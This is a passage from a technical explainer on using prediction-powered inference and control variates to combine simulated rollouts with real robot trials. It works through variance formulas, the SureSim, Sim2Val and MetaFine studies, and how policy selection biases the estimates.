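Extra rollouts shrink the first term towards zero, so PPI with many rollouts beats real trials alone if Var(Y − F) is smaller than Var(Y). For outcomes that are either success or failure,

Var(Y − F) = D − *b*²,

where D is the share of scenes in which the robot and the evaluator disagree, and *b* is the average rectifier. For a policy with a true success rate near 50%, Var(Y) is 0.25, so an evaluator with little overall bias has to disagree with the robot in fewer than a quarter of the scenes. For a policy that succeeds 95% of the time, Var(Y) is only 0.0475, and an evaluator that is wrong in one scene out of ten makes the estimate worse.

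Suppose that in the 100 paired scenes above, the policy succeeded both on the robot and in the evaluator in 60 scenes, only on the robot in 5, and only in the evaluator in 15. Then D is 20% and Var(Y − F) is 0.19, compared with 0.2275 for Var(Y). The standard error falls from 4.8 points to 4.4, which is what about 120 real trials alone would give.

PPI++, a 2023 refinement by Angelopoulos, John Duchi and Tijana Zrnic, gives the simulated rollouts a weight λ:

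estimate = real success rate + λ × (simulated rate on extra scenes − simulated rate on paired scenes).

A weight of 0 ignores the evaluator and a weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI. Any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, because the two simulated rates have the same expected value. The variance is smallest at

λ = Cov(Y, F) / [(1 + *n*/*N*) × Var(F)],

where it equals

[Var(Y)/*n*] × [1 − ρ²*N*/(*n* + *N*)],

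with ρ the correlation between real and simulated outcomes in the same scene. In the example ρ is 0.54 and the best weight is 0.59. The standard error falls to 4.0 points, equivalent to 142 real trials.

The table shows how many real trials each method needs to match the precision of 100 real trials alone, if Y and F have equal variance and extra rollouts are unlimited.

| Correlation ρ | Ordinary PPI | Best weight |
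|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 140 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 75 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 19 |

If the developer knows the best weight, using it is never worse than using real trials alone. In practice the developer has to estimate it, often from very few pairs of simulated and real trials.

This weighting is a form of control variates, an older technique for reducing noise. The technique compares a quantity's sample average with its known average and uses the gap to adjust the estimate of a correlated quantity. With unlimited rollouts, the evaluator's average is known and the two formulas are identical.

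Even a perfect simulator can replace only some of the real trials when a policy's outcome depends partly on chance. Suppose a policy succeeds 70% of the time on average, and its success rate varies between scenes with a standard deviation of 20 points. Differences between scenes account for 0.04 of the total variance of 0.21, or 19%, and the rest is chance within a scene. A perfect simulator that averages many rollouts per scene would reduce the number of real trials needed by 19%. With one rollout per scene, the reduction would be about 4%, because the simulated outcome also depends on chance. If the standard deviation between scenes is 40 points, the reductions are 76% with many rollouts and 58% with one.

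### SureSim

Badithela and colleagues tested PPI on a real Franka arm with their method, SureSim. Their simulator, ManiSkill3, is a physics engine rather than a learned model, but PPI requires no assumption about how the simulated scores are produced.

They first needed a way to make a simulated copy of each real scene. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and generated a 3D model of each from a single image. They aligned the simulated robot and cameras with the real ones, copied the table's texture and imported a 3D scan of the background. For the extra rollouts, they took more than 2,100 object models from an existing library and dropped those without a real counterpart.

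They also tried to keep chance from hiding the agreement between the simulator and the robot. They used the same random seed for both runs of a pair and averaged the simulated score over 20 rollouts that started within a 2-centimetre square around the real starting position.

The first policy was trained on 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate and tested on other objects. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a grasp. Each pair covered one object, and its real score was the average of five trials from different positions, so the 60 pairs in the main result represent 300 real rollouts. The second policy was π0, a VLA fine-tuned on seven objects, and each of its pairs covered one object in one position. For each test, the researchers averaged results over 100 random draws of 60 pairs.

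| Policy and test | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of rectifier | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, up to 700 extra objects | 0.72 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

For the tomato policy, the 90% interval narrowed by 14.4%, from 0.187 to 0.16. The last row shows the failure that the variance formula predicts. In the three easier positions, π0 averaged 0.98 in real trials, so the simulator had almost no variation to predict and its errors added noise. No version of the method beat real trials alone there.

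### Why the gain falls short of the formula

The large-sample formula gives an interval for the tomato policy that is about 25% narrower with 700 extra objects and 28% narrower with unlimited ones. Badithela and colleagues got a 14.4% reduction because their intervals are valid for any number of trials, while the formula holds only when there are many.

They used a betting method by Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas. For each candidate value *m* of the true average, one imaginary gambler bets that the observed scores will tend to be above *m* and another bets that they will tend to be below it. If *m* is correct, both games are fair, and the chance that either gambler ever reaches 20 times their starting stake is at most 10%. The 90% interval contains every *m* for which neither gambler has reached that amount. The method only requires that scores lie between known limits.

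That generality makes the interval wider when there are few pairs. A score lies between 0 and 1, but a real-minus-simulated difference lies between −1 and 1, so the interval has to allow for rare values across a range twice as wide, which 60 pairs might not include. For the two variances in the table's first row, Bernstein's inequality, a simpler bound of the same kind, gives an interval with 60 pairs that is only 5% narrower for the rectifier than for the real scores. With 600 pairs, it is 21% narrower.

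Extra simulated rollouts can't remove this limit. Badithela and colleagues resampled their library for π0 to add up to 50,000 rollouts, but SureSim's interval reached its minimum width within the first 5,000. A version that computes separate intervals for the rectifier and the simulated average, then adds them, needed far more rollouts to get there.

The guarantee also depends on where the extra scenes come from. For π0 in four positions, the average simulated score was 0.820 on the real objects' models and 0.772 on the library's. The corrected estimate therefore averages about 0.78, below the average real score of 0.825. The lower estimate is right if the 120 real objects are an unusually easy sample of the kitchen objects the researchers care about. If the library's models are instead harder to grasp than those kitchen objects, the estimate is almost five points too low. Badithela and colleagues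 treat both sets as samples from one distribution and acknowledge that no sufficiently large collection of real objects with matching models exists.

### Intervals that are too narrow

The case for simulation is much stronger in driving. *Sim2Val* (2025) applied control variates to an internal simulator that reconstructs logged drives and renders new camera views when the car leaves its original path. Real and simulated results had a correlation above 0.9 for both metrics tested, including the closest distance to another road user at intersections. For that metric, 138 paired events and 781 extra simulated ones gave an interval as narrow as 807 real events alone would give.

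This is a variance reduction of 83%. The formula allows at most 85% with that ratio of extra to paired events, so a better simulator could hardly have helped. A continuous distance carries more information than a yes/no outcome, and each simulated event came from the log of the real drive it was paired with. A developer who scores a new robot policy on whether it folds a shirt has neither advantage.

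Badithela and colleagues question whether Sim2Val's intervals are valid. Sim2Val estimates the variance from the paired data and uses it in Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds how often an average falls far from its expected value. The inequality requires the true variance or an upper bound on it. With few pairs, the estimated variance can be too small, partly because Sim2Val chooses the weight that minimizes the estimated variance on those same pairs.

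They tested this on artificial data with a known average, using 100 pairs, a correlation of 0.97 and up to 10,000 extra simulated scores. As the number of simulated scores grew, the control-variate intervals at the lower confidence levels contained the true average less often than their stated confidence level. This happened mostly in the settings where they were narrower than SureSim's intervals. They were both narrower and valid only at 99% confidence, and a developer with real data can't tell whether a narrower interval is valid. SureSim's intervals met their stated confidence level in every setting.

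Chebyshev intervals also widen quickly as the confidence level rises. Going from 90% to 99.9% confidence makes them ten times wider, compared with about 1.6 times for bounds like SureSim's. The same warning about small samples applies to PPI++, because its usual intervals rely on a normal approximation and a weight estimated from the pairs. A developer can avoid part of the problem by setting the weight from earlier trials.

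### MetaFine

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe MetaFine, an evaluation platform for precise tasks such as grasping a particular part of an object. Its protocol for real robots uses PPI in five stages:

1. The platform publishes a distribution of object positions and other conditions for each task.
2. It draws *n* + *N* scenes and picks the *n* paired ones at random, so a laboratory can't choose easy scenes for its real trials.
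3. The laboratory scans its workspace with a phone, and software turns the scan into a simulated scene.
4. The laboratory runs all the scenes in simulation and the *n* paired ones on the robot.
5. The platform reports the corrected estimate and a finite-sample interval.

Xu and colleagues tested combining simulated rollouts with real trials on two policies, π0.5 and π0, which had to grasp a block shaped like the letter E. They ran three sets of 20 paired trials per policy, 1,000 extra simulated rollouts, and 300 separate real trials as a reference.

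| Policy | Real trials only, three sets | PPI, three sets | 300-trial reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 75%, 55%, 75% | 70%, 66%, 71% | 65.0% |
| π0 | 65%, 65%, 55% | 57%, 57%, 62% | 60.3% |

With PPI, the standard deviation between sets fell from 11.5 to 2.6 points for π0.5 and from 5.8 to 2.9 points for π0. Xu and colleagues conclude that PPI gives much more stable estimates.

Their own trial counts make this doubtful. For π0.5, real and simulated outcomes differed in 19 of the 60 paired scenes and had a correlation of 0.32. For π0, they differed in 15 scenes and had a correlation of 0.48. With pass/fail outcomes at these rates, ordinary PPI should be less precise than real trials alone. For 20 pairs, the formula gives π0.5 a standard error of 12.5 points with PPI and 10.4 without it. For π0, the standard errors are 11.3 and 10.9.

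Three estimates with a standard error of 12.5 points would fall as close together as π0.5's did about 4% of the time. The corresponding figure for π0 is 6%. The stability could be luck, or the simulated and real averages may have moved together between sets for a reason the counts don't show, and three sets per policy are too few to tell which. Based on the same counts, using the best weight would reduce the number of real trials needed by about 10% for π0.5 and 22% for π0.

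### With a video world model as the simulator

SureSim and MetaFine both use physics engines. Badithela and colleagues named video world models as a next step, but there seems to be no published test of PPI with one as of October 2026. *RoboFQE* (Deng, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways of evaluating robot policies, but it mentions PPI only for physics simulators and lists video-model evaluators separately.

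Pairing should be easier with a video model, because the first camera frame of the real trial can serve as the start frame of the rollout and nobody has to build 3D models. The extra scenes are harder to get, because each needs its own photograph from the same distribution. Thousands more rollouts from the photographs of the paired scenes would give no information about other scenes. The developer gets half of the possible variance reduction with as many extra scenes as paired ones, and 80% with four times as many.

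Published correlations for video models compare success rates across policies, so they give little indication of how many real trials PPI would save. That depends on how well the evaluator predicts a single policy's outcome in each scene. Suppose two policies succeed 20% and 80% of the time, and the evaluator labels each policy's rollouts successful at random, at that policy's real success rate. The evaluator's success rates would correlate perfectly with the real ones across the two policies, but its labels would be uncorrelated with real outcomes within each policy. Ordinary PPI would then need twice as many real trials to reach the same precision as using real trials alone.

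The per-scene correlation can be calculated from the evaluator's two error rates. If *f* and *g* are again the shares of real successes and real failures that it mislabels, and *q* is its overall success rate for the policy,

ρ = (1 − *f* − *g*) × √[*p*(1 − *p*) / (*q*(1 − *q*))].

WorldLine, the video model used to choose among action plans, was right about 74% of the time in a separate test. If *f* and *g* are both 26%, ρ is 0.48 for a policy that succeeds half the time, and simulated rollouts would save at most 23% of the real trials. For a policy that succeeds 90% of the time, they would save about 10%.

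These figures may be too optimistic, because many accuracy tests replay recorded actions. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026), which checks the rewards used to train VLA policies, generates each video from the initial image and the actions the robot executed. A closed-loop rollout is harder to match with reality, because the policy may choose different actions in the world model than on the robot. The extra scenes have no recorded actions, so their rollouts must be closed-loop, and the paired rollouts must be too. If the developer replays actions in the pairs instead, the rectifier corrects for replay error rather than closed-loop error, and the estimate is no longer unbiased.

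The predictions can also come from a learned critic instead of generated video. Deng and colleagues adapt fitted Q evaluation to camera images, using a success detector to supply the missing rewards. On the longest LIBERO tasks, their critic's error in estimated return was 5.6%, compared with 54.4% for the best world-model evaluator. If the critic can also tell hard scenes from easy ones for a single policy, a developer could use its predictions as F and score thousands of photographs quickly. Deng and colleagues measured errors in average return, so this still needs to be tested.

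### Selection breaks the guarantee

PPI gives an unbiased estimate of a policy's performance if the policy was chosen before the trials. A developer who has just picked the top-scoring checkpoint can violate this condition in several ways, all of which make the estimate too high.

A rectifier reused from earlier policies or measured on randomly chosen checkpoints leaves the selected checkpoint's own bias in the estimate, as the correction for a constant offset does. In the 50-checkpoint example, that bias is about 13.5 points.

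An evaluator's error can also depend on how good the policy is. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared video-model outcomes with the results in RoboTwin for four policies on three two-armed tasks at two difficulty levels. For the baseline models, the fitted line was

evaluator score = 0.919 × true rate + 0.087.

By this line, a policy that succeeds 80% of the time scores 82.2% and one that succeeds 20% of the time scores 27.1%. Applying the stronger policy's rectifier of −2.2 points to the weaker policy would leave its score almost five points too high. DreamTrue's model had an average bias of 0.4 points over the 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty, but its typical error on a single combination was 7.1 points. *Physical AI* also concludes that a substitute for real evaluation needs to be validated for the policies and conditions in question.

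Fresh paired trials of the winner correct the rectifier, but the developer must also rerun the extra simulations. In the 50-checkpoint example, the winner's score of 84% includes about five points of luck from its original 100 rollouts. Adding a correct rectifier of −13.5 points gives about 70%, but the true rate is 65%. New rollouts on new scenes remove this bias.

Another mistake is to use the same paired trials to choose a policy and to certify it. Suppose five shortlisted policies all have a true success rate of 67%, and the developer runs 50 paired trials of each and picks the one with the highest corrected estimate. With a per-scene correlation of 0.5 and a good weight, each estimate has a standard error of 5.8 points, so the highest of the five will be about 6.8 points too high on average. With real trials alone, it would be 7.7 points too high. PPI reduces the winner's curse here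 only because it reduces the noise. A standard 95% interval around the winner's estimate would contain its true rate about 88% of the time.

### A valid sequence

The remedy is the same as for real trials alone, with fresh data after the last choice. For the 50-checkpoint example, the steps could be as follows:

1. **Shortlist.** Score all 50 checkpoints in the evaluator and keep the top five.
2. **Choose.** Run 50 paired trials of each and pick the best. These 250 real trials take about ten hours. They can also supply the weight λ, here 0.6, because any weight fixed before the next step leaves the estimate unbiased.
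3. **Freeze.** Write down the checkpoint, the evaluator and judge, the success criterion, the weight, the number of trials and any pass mark.
4. **Draw.** Take 1,100 new scenes at random from the conditions of interest and pick 100 of them at random for real trials.
5. **Run.** Run the policy in the evaluator on all 1,100 scenes and on the robot in the 100 chosen ones.
6. **Report.** Publish the corrected estimate and its interval, whatever they are.

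Suppose the policy succeeds in 67 of the 100 real trials. The evaluator shows success in 80 of the matching rollouts and in 79% of the 1,000 others. The corrected estimate is

67 + 0.6 × (79 − 80) = 66.4%.

If the robot and the evaluator both succeeded in 63 scenes, only the robot in 4 and only the evaluator in 17, their outcomes have a correlation of 0.50 and the standard error is 4.1 points. The 95% interval runs from 58% to 75%, compared with 58% to 76% from the real trials alone. Both intervals use the normal approximation, and one with a finite-sample guarantee would be wider. The simulated rollouts reduce the standard error as much as 29 extra real trials, which would take a little over an hour on the robot.

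For one policy, that gain is too small to justify arranging 1,000 scenes by hand. Using that many scenes makes more sense if the photographs already exist, for example from cameras at a site where the robot works, and the developer will reuse them for later winners. Each new winner still needs its own paired trials. If the developer uses the evaluator's results on these scenes to tune the next policy, that policy also needs new scenes.

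If the plan allows testing the runner-up after the winner fails, the runner-up needs fresh paired trials, and the Bonferroni correction raises the confidence level of both intervals to 97.5%.

The same method can estimate the winner's advantage over the incumbent. Both policies run in every paired scene, Y becomes the difference between their real outcomes, and F becomes the difference between their simulated ones. The evaluator must then predict in which scenes the two policies will differ, which is harder than predicting which scenes are difficult, so the correlation and the reduction in real trials may well be smaller.
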